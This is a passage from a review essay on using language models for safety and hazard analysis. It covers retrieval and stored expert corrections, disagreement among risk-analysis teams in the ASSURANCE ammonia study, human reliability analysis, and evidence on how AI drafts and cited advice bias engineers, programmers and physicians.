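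This makes the 67% less impressive, since a model that always reports a risk has more chances to name one that the reviewers will accept. The percentages in the last column also match fractions of 174 (58 test scenarios times three reviewers), so they probably count individual reviewers' judgements rather than separate new risks. Even so, reviewers with 15 to 45 years of experience accepted additions to analyses that the company had already finished and its clients had approved. A model's extra entries can evidently help experts notice an omission, if the experts are willing to read through many false alarms.

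Esposito and colleagues conclude that the models can discover risks that humans couldn't, but the evidence is weak. The profile table lists only two analysts, a system administrator with three years' experience and a cipher operator with five. The answer format may also have affected the result. The fine-tuned model, which had learned to give brief, structured answers, added no risks either, and like the humans it scored zero on whether its answers helped a reader take action. If the analysts answered as briefly, they had little opportunity to raise new risks.

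The models with retrieval hallucinated least, but the study defines hallucination as naming a threat or vulnerability that isn't in the standard's tables, or confusing one with another. By that definition, the human analysts hallucinated in about half of the scenarios. A model that can look up the tables has an obvious advantage on this measure. With retrieval, GPT-4 used the official terms more reliably but raised more false alarms, and its precision fell from 57% to 49%.

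Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. It nearly doubled GPT-3.5's precision, but the resulting model never added a risk that was missing from the reference answer. One would expect this from training on a company's old analyses, because the model learns to reproduce the experts' omissions along with their findings.

### Similar words, different systems

Later tests confirm that retrieval can help, but not with every task. It tripled accuracy in one of Iyenghar's experiments on machine safety. In *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026), records of earlier accidents raised the overall score of a model's analyses from 3.34 to 3.72, but its F1 score for assigning cause labels rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49.

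*SAFARI* tests automotive risk rating with an almost ideal store of past cases. Nine models each rated 1,000 cases in which a car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. For each case, the program supplied three examples from a store of 1,600 expert-rated cases of the same malfunction. The best model, GPT-5.5, still chose the right safety integrity level in only 42% of cases. Its macro-F1 score, which gives every level equal weight, was 0.26. The models were never run without examples, so we can't tell how much the examples helped, but they clearly weren't enough. When the models also had to write out their reasoning, the share of safety-relevant cases that they rated as needing no special safety level rose from 15% to 41%.

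A search usually matches records by their language, but risk depends on the physical system. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) argues that general language similarity misses both the differences between manufacturing systems and the order of their processes. A leak before a heating step can have different consequences from the same leak after it. *AISA* (2026), a study of a safety assistant for highway construction, found that retrieving past accidents was feasible. However, it used only one description of each activity and warns that the results depend on how users phrase their queries.

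### Do stored corrections improve the next analysis?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether stored expert corrections improve later hazard analyses. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, suggests that the field has concentrated on other methods. The main method was prompting in 38 papers and retrieval from documents in 15. The reviewers conclude that most approaches lack a controlled process for recording expert review and for updating an analysis when the product changes.

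*From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) specifies how corrections enter a structural engineering system. The system's agents estimated a steel bracket's dimensions from a photograph, calculated the stresses and wrote a report, all in 22 minutes for about a dollar. An engineer then measures the real part. For each wrong dimension, the program adds a rule to the agent's memory to prefer the measured value for similar inputs. If the same kind of mistake recurs, the program also adds an instruction to the agent's standing prompt.

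Such a rule stores a number without a reason. If the agent estimated a thickness of 5 mm and the engineer measured 6 mm, the next bracket that looks similar could still be 5 mm thick. A note that a photograph can't establish thickness would be more useful. Wilke demonstrated only one cycle and so did not test whether the stored rules help with a second bracket.

The closest measurement comes from office work. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) had AI agents fail at a task and then repair their work through rounds of feedback until it passed. Other agents then did a related task with the record of the failed attempt, the record of the repaired one, or no record. The table shows the results when agents received the full history.

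| Related tasks completed | No record | Failed attempt | Repaired attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance and consulting procedures | 42% | 23% | 67% |
| Banking, law and consulting, with earlier file changes | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| Banking, law and consulting, text only | 47% | 45% | 45% |

The repaired record clearly helped in the first set, where agents using it completed 46 tasks that agents had failed with the uncorrected record. In 22 of those tasks, an agent with no record had also succeeded, so the correction only undid the harm done by the failed attempt. A firm that wants to know whether its store is useful should therefore compare it with an empty store as well as an uncorrected one.

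The agents benefited most from a procedure for opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards. With the repaired record, violations of this rule fell from 55 to two. Reusing specific decisions was more dangerous. In one banking task, the request was to discount cash flows from the middle of the year, but the stored record described a year-end calculation as approved by the user. The agent calculated both and wrongly submitted the year-end result.

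The same distinction applies to machine safety. "Find out who removes the guard for cleaning" is good advice for almost any machine, but "Level c, because people can step clear" is right for a gate only if it moves slowly.

### How experts' knowledge gets into the store

These experiments start with corrections that already exist, but in practice someone has to persuade busy experts to provide them. In 2025, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues spent 12 weeks observing a university team building a chatbot that gives teaching advice (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). An engineering firm could easily run into the same problems as this team.

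The developers first wanted to record real consultations between instructors and teaching experts, but gave up because recording could discourage people from speaking openly. They then staged four conversations, which produced too little material. Next, they built a program that simulated an instructor, and 18 paid experts typed answers to its questions. This produced more than 130 conversations, but the questions became repetitive, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time.

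That was still too little for training, so the developers used a model to generate 1,000 artificial conversations in the same style. They didn't check these directly before training on them. The experts were also supposed to rate the chatbot's answers but found it tedious, so the developers, who felt they had learned how the experts would judge, took over most of the rating. As a result, much of what the team used as expert knowledge came from a model or from developers imitating the experts.

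A safety team under deadline could easily do the same. A store of generated "expert comments" about roller hazards would look much fuller than one with twelve real comments but contain no more experience. Experts may also hold back what they know. One expert in the study joked uneasily about the system taking her job while she was "giving it all my tips and tricks". Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts exactly how the project will use their contributions and bringing them back regularly to review generated examples.

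### Wrong, outdated and misplaced corrections

A stored correction can be wrong even if many people or programs arrive at it independently. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) gives an example from software. Many earlier runs had produced the rule that an agent reading a long list should stop at the first page with fewer entries than the maximum. The agent assumed a maximum of 20 entries per page, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the rule. The developers had to find and rewrite the rule by hand because their system had no way to mark guidance as contradicted, outdated or harmful.

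Safety advice can spread in the same way. If engineers recommend protective gloves for twenty machines, a store that ranks comments by frequency will put gloves near the top for the twenty-first, even if that machine has counter-rotating rollers that can catch a glove and pull the hand in.

Some systems test a correction before they keep it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes one that repeats a task from the same starting point with and without the correction, and saves the correction only if the result improves. *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes another that adds verified fault cases to its store and can learn from records of software changes that operators had to reverse. Hazard analysis has no comparably quick test, because a hazard that the analysis missed may not hurt anyone for years, and a lack of accidents may be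 due to luck.

Other corrections are right when written but become wrong later. If the operator fits a faster motor to the gate, the comment that people can step clear is out of date. For medical devices, Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that each stored item include its source document and version, its assumptions, the reviewer's decision and reason, and a history of changes. When engineers change the alarm timing of an infusion pump, the program would find the affected items and send them to experts for approval again. The design is sensible, but its makers have not tested it yet. They plan to compare the whole system with simple prompting and ordinary retrieval, which would not isolate the effect of the stored decisions.

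Recording where a correction applies also reduces the risk of using it at the wrong site. *COUNTERMEM* saves the conditions with each correction and checks them against the new task. But an expert may not think to state a condition that everyone at her plant takes for granted. For example, an operator might write "close valve 12 before opening the filter" without naming the production line he means, and at another plant valve 12 could be part of the cooling system.

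### Who may change the store

A bad edit to a shared store can affect every later draft, so someone has to control who can edit it. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that develops recommendation software. An agent can propose a lesson with the supporting code, measurements and conditions, but a person must approve it before other tasks can use it. *Decision Context* (2026) turns corrections into rules and labels each rule with the name of the person or program it came from, so a later reader can ask why the rule exists.

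A safety store needs both, and it must control deletions as strictly as additions. If a production manager deletes a warning because it keeps causing delays, the next draft may omit the hazard, and nothing in the draft will alert its reviewer to the omission. A record of deletions would at least show the reviewer that someone had removed the warning.

Conflicts between experts should be handled differently from outdated entries. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a model takes notes on feedback about its writing, and newer feedback replaces older notes that contradict it. In one example, "avoid experimental language" became "embrace lexical anarchy". Replacing notes makes sense for matters of taste, where the user's latest wish should count, but in safety engineering the latest comment may come from the person who knows the machine least. If a maintenance technician writes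 that people can't escape the rollers and a designer later writes that they can, the store should keep both comments with their reasons. The technician may be thinking of cleaning with the guard off, and the designer of normal operation.

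## How far experts agree with one another, and models with themselves

A store of expert comments can hold two that conflict, but a risk table usually has room for only one number. Most tests of models use a single reference answer, such as the one PLr per safety function in Iyenghar's first study, which avoids this difficulty. If a second group of experts would have written a different reference, a model that matches the first group has only reproduced that group's judgement.

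### Seven teams, one ammonia store

As part of the ASSURANCE project, seven European teams separately analysed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results. The teams included the British safety regulator, a large consultancy, research institutes and a university. They worked from the same documents, had one site visit, and saw the answers to each other's questions.

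Six teams estimated how often the same 11 accidents would happen, although one team gave no figure for two of them and another gave none for the 10-inch discharge pipe. The results differed widely, so the coordinators specified some basic facts, such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries per year, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for seven of the accidents.

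| Accident | Each team's own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |

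Much of the disagreement about pipes was really about the question. The teams mostly calculated

breaks per year = breaks per metre per year × length × share of the year in use.

For the feed pipe, two teams used almost the same failure rate, about one break a year per 10 million metres. One team applied it to 966 metres of pipe and expected a break every 10,500 years, while the other applied it to 50 metres and expected one every 200,000 years. After the coordinators set the length at 10 metres and the use at 8,000 hours a year, both teams got one break in 1.1 million years.

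Other differences were matters of judgement. The teams chose different failure databases, or different numbers from the same database. Some counted valves and flanges as part of the pipe, and some added a correction for vibration and corrosion. They also disagreed about which causes of failure to include.

That last choice largely explains the spread in estimates for the truck unloading arm. One team divided the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published failure data existed only for the mechanical break, so the team had to guess the other three rates, and these guesses made up most of its total. Even with the common assumptions, it expected an accident every 480 years, while the lowest estimate was one in 6.7 million years. Without this team, the highest estimate would be only 40 times the lowest.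 But its analysis may be the most complete, since trucks sometimes move during unloading.

The truck tank is the oddest case, because the teams' disagreement grew 20-fold when they used common assumptions. One team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. Multiplying that team's own failure rate for a tank by the agreed 15 hours a year that trucks spend on site gives about one rupture in 90 million years, but the table lists one in 210,000. The team may have left out the 15 hours, or the number may be a misprint. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the range narrowed to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck unloading arm, but their own figures for the truck tank and the ship unloading arm contradict this.

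The six teams agreed much more closely on ranking. At first, four of them rated an accident at the ship unloading arm as the most likely, and all six did under common assumptions. The seventh team, which counted the independent failures needed for each accident instead of estimating frequencies, ranked it among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute such reversals to counting barriers without considering how strong each one is.

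The teams' estimates of the consequences also varied. For a ruptured pressurised tank in calm weather, their estimates of the distance within which the gas could kill at least 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A town planner's safety zone would therefore depend heavily on which team the plant had hired.

All seven teams identified the most important accidents, although their lists differed substantially in detail. This is encouraging for hazard identification, but Lauridsen and colleagues warn that the agreement concerns accidents that matter outside the plant. They also warn that the teams' techniques differ greatly in how well they find hazards and preventive measures for the people running the plant.

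If one of these teams had corrected a language model's draft, the draft would have ended up with that team's numbers. A study that used another team's report as the reference answer could then have scored the corrected draft as wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Predicting operators' mistakes

ASSURANCE had no correct answers to compare the teams' results with, because getting them would have meant waiting for accidents to happen. Human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates the chance that an operator will fail at a necessary task, partly avoids this problem because researchers can watch operators in a simulator. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2014, did this at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, with organisations from ten countries.

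Licensed crews responded to two kinds of simulated emergency, a leaking steam generator and a loss of the water that feeds it. Analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks and what would make those tasks difficult. The study assesses 14 applications of human reliability analysis (HRA) methods, including separate applications of SPAR-H by two teams. It rightly compares the analysts' reasons as well as their probabilities, because an analyst can get the probability right while expecting the wrong difficulty.

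Most methods were used by only one team each, however, so a poor prediction could be due to either the method or the team. In a follow-up study on a US plant's training simulator, several teams used the same method, and they could also visit the plant and interview its trainers. The teams' diaries showed that people using the same method can still work differently, since even the time they spent on the analysis varied significantly.

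A simulator also can't settle every disagreement. Suppose ten crews all succeed at a task. With the kind of Bayesian calculation that the NRC uses, the 95% range for the chance of failure runs from almost zero to about 22%. If one analyst had predicted a 1 in 100 chance of failure and another 1 in 10,000, both predictions would be compatible with that result. The experiment could refute an analyst who thought the task practically impossible, but telling which of the other two was right would take hundreds of crews.

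### Claude's analysis of a leaking steam generator

Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), at the institute in Halden, later gave a similar problem to a language model, Claude Opus 4.1. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, they asked it to write a simple and a complex scenario for a leaking steam generator, then to analyse both with IDHEAS-ECA, a newer HRA method from the US regulator. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

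The scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic procedures and alarms. But Claude had no documents from any plant, and some of the pressures at which safety systems start may have come from different plant designs. A reader with general knowledge of reactors could easily miss this, because each value looks reasonable on its own.

The analysis was weaker than the scenarios. Claude skipped the required narrative and timeline, used labels from other methods, and split the operators' work into six possible failures. The reviewers explained that analysts commonly treat cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as one task, because each affects the other, and that two more of the six belonged in that task. Splitting a task this way can raise the estimated risk. Four linked tasks, each with a 1% chance of failure and treated as independent, give a total of almost 4%, compared with 1%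 for a single combined task.

Claude also described some failures as "dominant" without calculating any probabilities, so the reviewers had no numbers to compare with their own. Their corrections nevertheless have a firmer basis than most expert feedback. A method's written rules specify whether a factor can have a "positive" effect, so any trained reviewer should give the same answer. Hildebrandt and Arigi present the two experts' comments together and don't measure how far they agreed. Measuring agreement would matter more for the probabilities than for these corrections.

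### Good lists, poor numbers

The same split between naming and measuring appears in consumer products. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had 13 safety professionals judge ChatGPT's analyses of everyday items such as hammers, dehumidifiers and fire extinguishers. The study appeared in 2025, but the analyses came from ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

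ChatGPT wrote an FMEA table that scored each way a product could fail from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which engineers use to decide what to fix first.

| Part of the analysis | Assessments rating it good or better |
|---|---|
| Completeness of the failure list | 79% |
| Correctness of the failure list | 71% |
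| Severity scores | 46% |
| Detection scores | 35% |
| Likelihood scores | 30% |

Multiplication magnifies small differences in scoring. Three scores of 5 give a priority number of 125. Lowering every score by one point gives 64, and raising every score by one point gives 216. Two raters who differ by no more than two points on each score can therefore produce priority numbers that differ more than threefold.

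Even a long failure list that impresses most readers can have a serious gap. One reviewer noticed that the analysis of fire extinguishers didn't identify the pressure vessel as a key component, although the vessel can explode and is critical enough to need regular inspection by an outside body.

The professionals disagreed too. In 24 assessments, they rated the completeness of the failure list poor three times and excellent four times. Collier and colleagues attribute the spread to disagreement between experts, but each person judged only one or two products, so part of it may come from real differences between ChatGPT's answers. To separate the two, every expert would have to rate the same answers.

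*SAFARI*, the automotive benchmark, had two engineers review each of its 3,000 cases. They agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer decided the rest. GPT-5.5 got only 42% of the risk levels right, so disagreement between experts can't explain most of its errors. But the reviewers had trained together on the same rules and were checking analyses that earlier workshops had produced. Two teams each writing an analysis from scratch, as in ASSURANCE, would probably agree less often.

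### Asking the same model again

A model can also give different answers to the same question, because software usually picks each next word partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. An early difference in wording can change the rest of the answer.

Collier and colleagues found that the same prompt could produce different numbers in the FMEA table or leave out a column. They considered the variation relatively minor but recommended saving every version of an answer. A reordered column is harmless, but a drop in a severity score from 8 to 6 may move a hazard below the company's threshold for action.

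Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike. SAFARI set it to 0.1, close to the minimum, on the models that allowed this. This is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but it can hide uncertainty from a user. If a model would otherwise rate a hazard "moderate" 55% of the time and "severe" 45% of the time, a low temperature makes it write "moderate" almost every time, and the engineer cannot see that the two ratings were almost equally likely.

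A model that gives stable answers across repeated runs can also still change them when the prompt changes. When SAFARI's models had to write out their reasoning before answering the same cases, GPT-5.5's share of correct risk levels fell from 42% to 21%, while Qwen3.5-122B's rose from 24% to 53%. An engineer who tested only one of these prompts would have picked the wrong model for the other. The 53% somewhat overstates Qwen's performance, because its macro-F1 score was only 0.25.

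A firm can easily measure this kind of variation by repeating the prompt. It could run the analysis ten times and send an engineer the items that change between runs. This would show her where the model is uncertain, but she would still have to check the items that stay the same, because a model can make the same mistake in all ten runs.

### Should an organisation keep expert disagreement or reduce it?

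One response is to treat disagreement as information. ASSURANCE supports this view, because the differences between teams often reflected choices that a single number would not show. For the large refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed a hole in 40% of the roof. All of these accidents are possible, but an average of the resulting distances would not describe any of them.

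Lauridsen and colleagues therefore want analysts to report their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to trace and judge them. If a store of expert feedback kept the teams' different definitions of the rupture, a model could present several scenarios instead of one.

This approach has limits. A planner has to decide where people may build houses, and a long list of incompatible estimates may encourage her to pick the most convenient one. Some disagreements also aren't worth preserving because they come from mistakes, such as a team forgetting that a truck is on site for only 15 hours a year.

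The other response is to treat the experts' subjectivity as the weakness. Liang, Meng and Mu (2026) argue in *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* that conventional analyses of large battery installations depend heavily on subjective expert knowledge because data are lacking. In their method, a language model specialised in the field maps the system's functions and how variations in one affect the others. They then convert this map into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it.

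A small invented example shows what the network contributes. Suppose the cooling fails in 2% of years. A battery fire follows in 10% of those years, and in 0.1% of the others. The yearly chance of a fire is

0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.003, or about 0.3%.

The calculation is explicit, and anyone can repeat it. It also shows which judgements matter. If another expert thinks that 30% of cooling failures lead to a fire, the result rises to 0.7%, so the two experts can see which estimate to debate. But the network doesn't show whether 10% or 30% is right, and it excludes any event that the language model left off the map, such as a firefighter opening a container full of explosive gas.

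The claim to reduce subjectivity also needs qualifying because a specialised language model learned from texts that experts wrote, so their judgements are still present, only without names or reasons attached. Liang and colleagues validate the method with recent battery accidents from around the world, which is better than asking experts whether the result looks plausible. Accidents can confirm that a path on the map is real, but to confirm a probability, researchers also need to know how many installations ran for how long without an accident.

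An organisation should remove disagreements that come from arithmetic, unclear definitions or facts that someone can look up at the plant. It should keep those that come from different scenarios or from causes that nobody has measured, at least until better evidence arrives.

### What averaging can repair

Averaging works well when errors are independent, because some are too high and others too low. With n estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

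spread of the average ÷ spread of one estimate = √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n).

If the errors are unrelated, the average of ten estimates has 32% of the spread of a single estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 74%, and averaging a thousand estimates only lowers it to about 71%. Ten runs of the same model share their training and their prompt, so their errors are probably far from independent. Experts who rely on the same failure database also have correlated errors, though to a lesser degree.

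The choice of average can matter more than the number of estimates. For the truck unloading arm, the ordinary mean of the six recalculated frequencies is one accident in 2,800 years. The geometric mean, which analysts often prefer for numbers that span several orders of magnitude, is one in 230,000 years. The highest team's estimate almost entirely determines the ordinary mean but has little influence on the geometric mean. Which average is better depends on whether that team was right about the flanges.

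Combining several lists of hazards is the counterpart to averaging. Collier and colleagues compared four AI tools and found that each covered different failures, with some overlap. They suggest merging the results, perhaps with a vote to remove outlandish entries. Merging can reduce omissions, but it produces a longer list to review. Voting is riskier, since it would delete a real hazard that only one model had found. In ASSURANCE, a vote might well have removed the hazard of the truck moving during unloading.

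### Structured elicitation and incident records

Structured elicitation is a more disciplined way of asking experts. The experts typically agree on definitions first, give separate estimates with ranges, explain their reasons, and may then revise their numbers. The second round of ASSURANCE was not designed as a full elicitation, but it shows how much agreeing on definitions can achieve. It reduced the disagreement over the discharge pipe from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6.

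It also shows that agreement can mislead. The coordinators set the pipe length at 10 metres to make the estimates comparable, but the feed pipe within the site is nearly a kilometre long. For the whole pipe, every team's answer would be far too low, however closely the answers matched. Asking experts for a range doesn't fully solve the problem, because they often make it too narrow. In an earlier reliability exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues mention, the error ranges given by individual teams were significantly narrower than the differences between teams.

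A language model can help run such a process, for instance by listing the terms that two experts use differently. But if it also proposes the first number, the experts' estimates are no longer independent.

Of these remedies, only calibration against incidents tests the estimates against events. It works best for things that happen often. A plant that records hundreds of false alarms a year can quickly learn whether its experts or its model overestimate them, and adjust later estimates.

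For rare accidents, a good record at one site proves very little. Even if the highest ASSURANCE estimate for the truck unloading arm were correct, there would be a 94% chance of 30 years without an accident. Under the lowest estimate, the chance would be practically 100%. Two years of records from 1,000 stations could show which estimate is closer, because we would expect about four accidents under the highest and none under the lowest. But the stations would have to be similar in relevant ways, such as how workers secure the trucks, and their operators would have to report the accidents. A new battery design has no such record, so for its first years the numbers depend on people's judgement, whether an engineer supplies them directly or a model learned them from what engineers wrote about older designs.

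## What happens to an expert's judgement when the AI writes the first draft

An engineer who reads a model's draft before analysing a machine may reach a different judgement from an engineer who starts without one. Psychologists have long studied two effects that could cause this. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or idea one sees. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to search less for evidence against it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag (errors of omission).

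Suppose a draft for the dough sheeter rates the roller injury as slight and doesn't mention cleaning. The engineer makes an error of commission if she lets "slight" stand, and an error of omission if she signs the draft without thinking about cleaning. She may be conscientious in both cases. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention.

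### No controlled experiment on safety engineers

No published study appears to have tested the effect of an AI draft directly, by giving some safety engineers the draft and others only a description of the system, then comparing how many real hazards each group found. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) sets out a theory of how AI drafts affect safety engineers, and calls for such experiments because nobody has measured the predicted effects.

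Two studies come fairly close. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) published the design of a controlled experiment before collecting any data. Practitioners would check a list of security threats with or without advice from a language model. The design could show whether the advice makes people accept false threats. It would reveal little about omissions, because the practitioners would start from a finished list.

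In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a team of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers used models to look for failures that earlier human analyses of a radiotherapy system had missed. Each member chose a model and a way of prompting it. This is a sensible use of a model because the human analyses already existed, so no AI draft could have influenced them. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether doing the human analysis first made a difference.

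The better evidence comes from other professions, mainly programming and medicine. It applies imperfectly to safety engineering, because a medical test case usually has a known diagnosis, whereas nobody knows how many hazards a new machine has.

### Programmers who started from a finished review

Code review resembles hazard analysis because the reviewer searches for faults without knowing how many there are. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers had 11 years of programming experience on average and completed 72 reviews under three conditions:

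- They reviewed the program alone.
- They started from a review that ChatGPT had written, which they could edit, cut or extend.
- They started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers that it was machine-made.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues in it. This doesn't prove bias, because many of those issues may have been real. Where the developers looked is more telling. Those who worked alone commented on widely different parts of the code, while those who started from a finished review mostly stayed near the places it mentioned.

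This is the best direct evidence that a draft narrows an expert's search. It also suggests that a draft makes a second reviewer less valuable, because two people who start from the same draft may both miss what it leaves out. They would probably look in different places and catch different faults if each started from a blank page.

Although the developers searched more narrowly with ChatGPT's review, they found about as many serious faults as they did alone, and more minor ones. The programs were at most 528 lines long, so a reviewer could read everything. A narrow search could miss more serious faults in a chemical plant with 200 diagrams, but this experiment can't confirm that.

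The drafts also saved no time. Even when the review named every planted fault, the developers had to work out what each comment meant and check it in the code. Doctors may face a similar problem when they edit AI replies to patients. Researchers who analysed 146,000 online conversations concluded that editing the drafts may take longer than writing the replies, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

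People may still like working from an AI draft. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the company WirelessCar in which developers compared a tool that gave them a complete review at the start with one that answered their questions on demand. Overall they preferred the complete review, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A safety team that chooses its workflow by asking engineers what they like could therefore end up starting from AI drafts, even though this narrows the engineers' search.

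### Doctors who received wrong advice

Biro and colleagues tested how well experts correct errors that appear in a draft. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians didn't adequately address the errors. About a quarter to a third did, far below the 90% catch rate assumed earlier for a HAZOP reviewer.

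*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

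The group with faulty advice scored 73% and the other group 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the lost benefit of good advice.

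*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals that measured their accuracy with and without advice. Correct advice made them more accurate, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. This is worrying for HAZOP worksheets, whose rows are often slow to check.

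Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
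|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A great deal | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was misleading, which shows that seniority alone is a poor safeguard. The figures don't describe ordinary practice, because the suggestions were simulated and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong.

Other experiments have found a weaker effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They switched sides in only 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Harmful switches occurred in about 7% of all assessments with or without time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

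### A citation can make wrong advice more convincing

Many safety tools now cite a standard or an incident report next to each hazard. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how citations affect expert judgement. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions about skin diseases unaided. They then saw a model's answers with sources, rated whether the sources supported those answers, and could change their own.

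The help raised the physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and only one got worse. In total, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

The citations made the model's advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched in 34% of cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, and in 77% if at least one did. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support for the model, but in only 8 of 23 with it.

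Those last numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also didn't randomly assign the citations, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been on harder questions, where the physicians were already less sure. The result still matters for retrieval, because an engineer who sees a genuine accident report next to a low severity rating may feel she has checked the rating, even if the report is about a different kind of machine.

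### When AI help improves the work

Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023). On a task outside the AI's competence, consultants with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it. The same tool improved performance on other tasks. Siddique calls this direct evidence that the structure of the collaboration decides whether AI helps or harms. That overstates the result, because the effect depended on whether the task lay within the AI's competence. This is a problem for safety engineers, who usually can't tell in advance which hazards of a new machine lie outside the AI's competence.

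Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each difference using Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

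The average hides a large difference between situations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

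Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If this holds in safety work, an experienced engineer's review should improve a draft, while a beginner's may only add errors.

They also found that combinations did better on open-ended creation tasks (g = 0.19) than on choices between fixed options (g = −0.27), although the effect for creation tasks wasn't significantly different from zero. Listing hazards is closer to a creation task, and rating their severity is closer to a choice between fixed options.

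Their automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies. AI agents found and analysed 420 papers with 1,955 results. The pattern is much the same: people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate comes from only 171 results. Human audits of the agents covered only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain extraction errors.

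In the update, splitting the work between people and AI was associated with better results. This may be because each did the part it does best, but the studies that split the work may also have differed in other ways.

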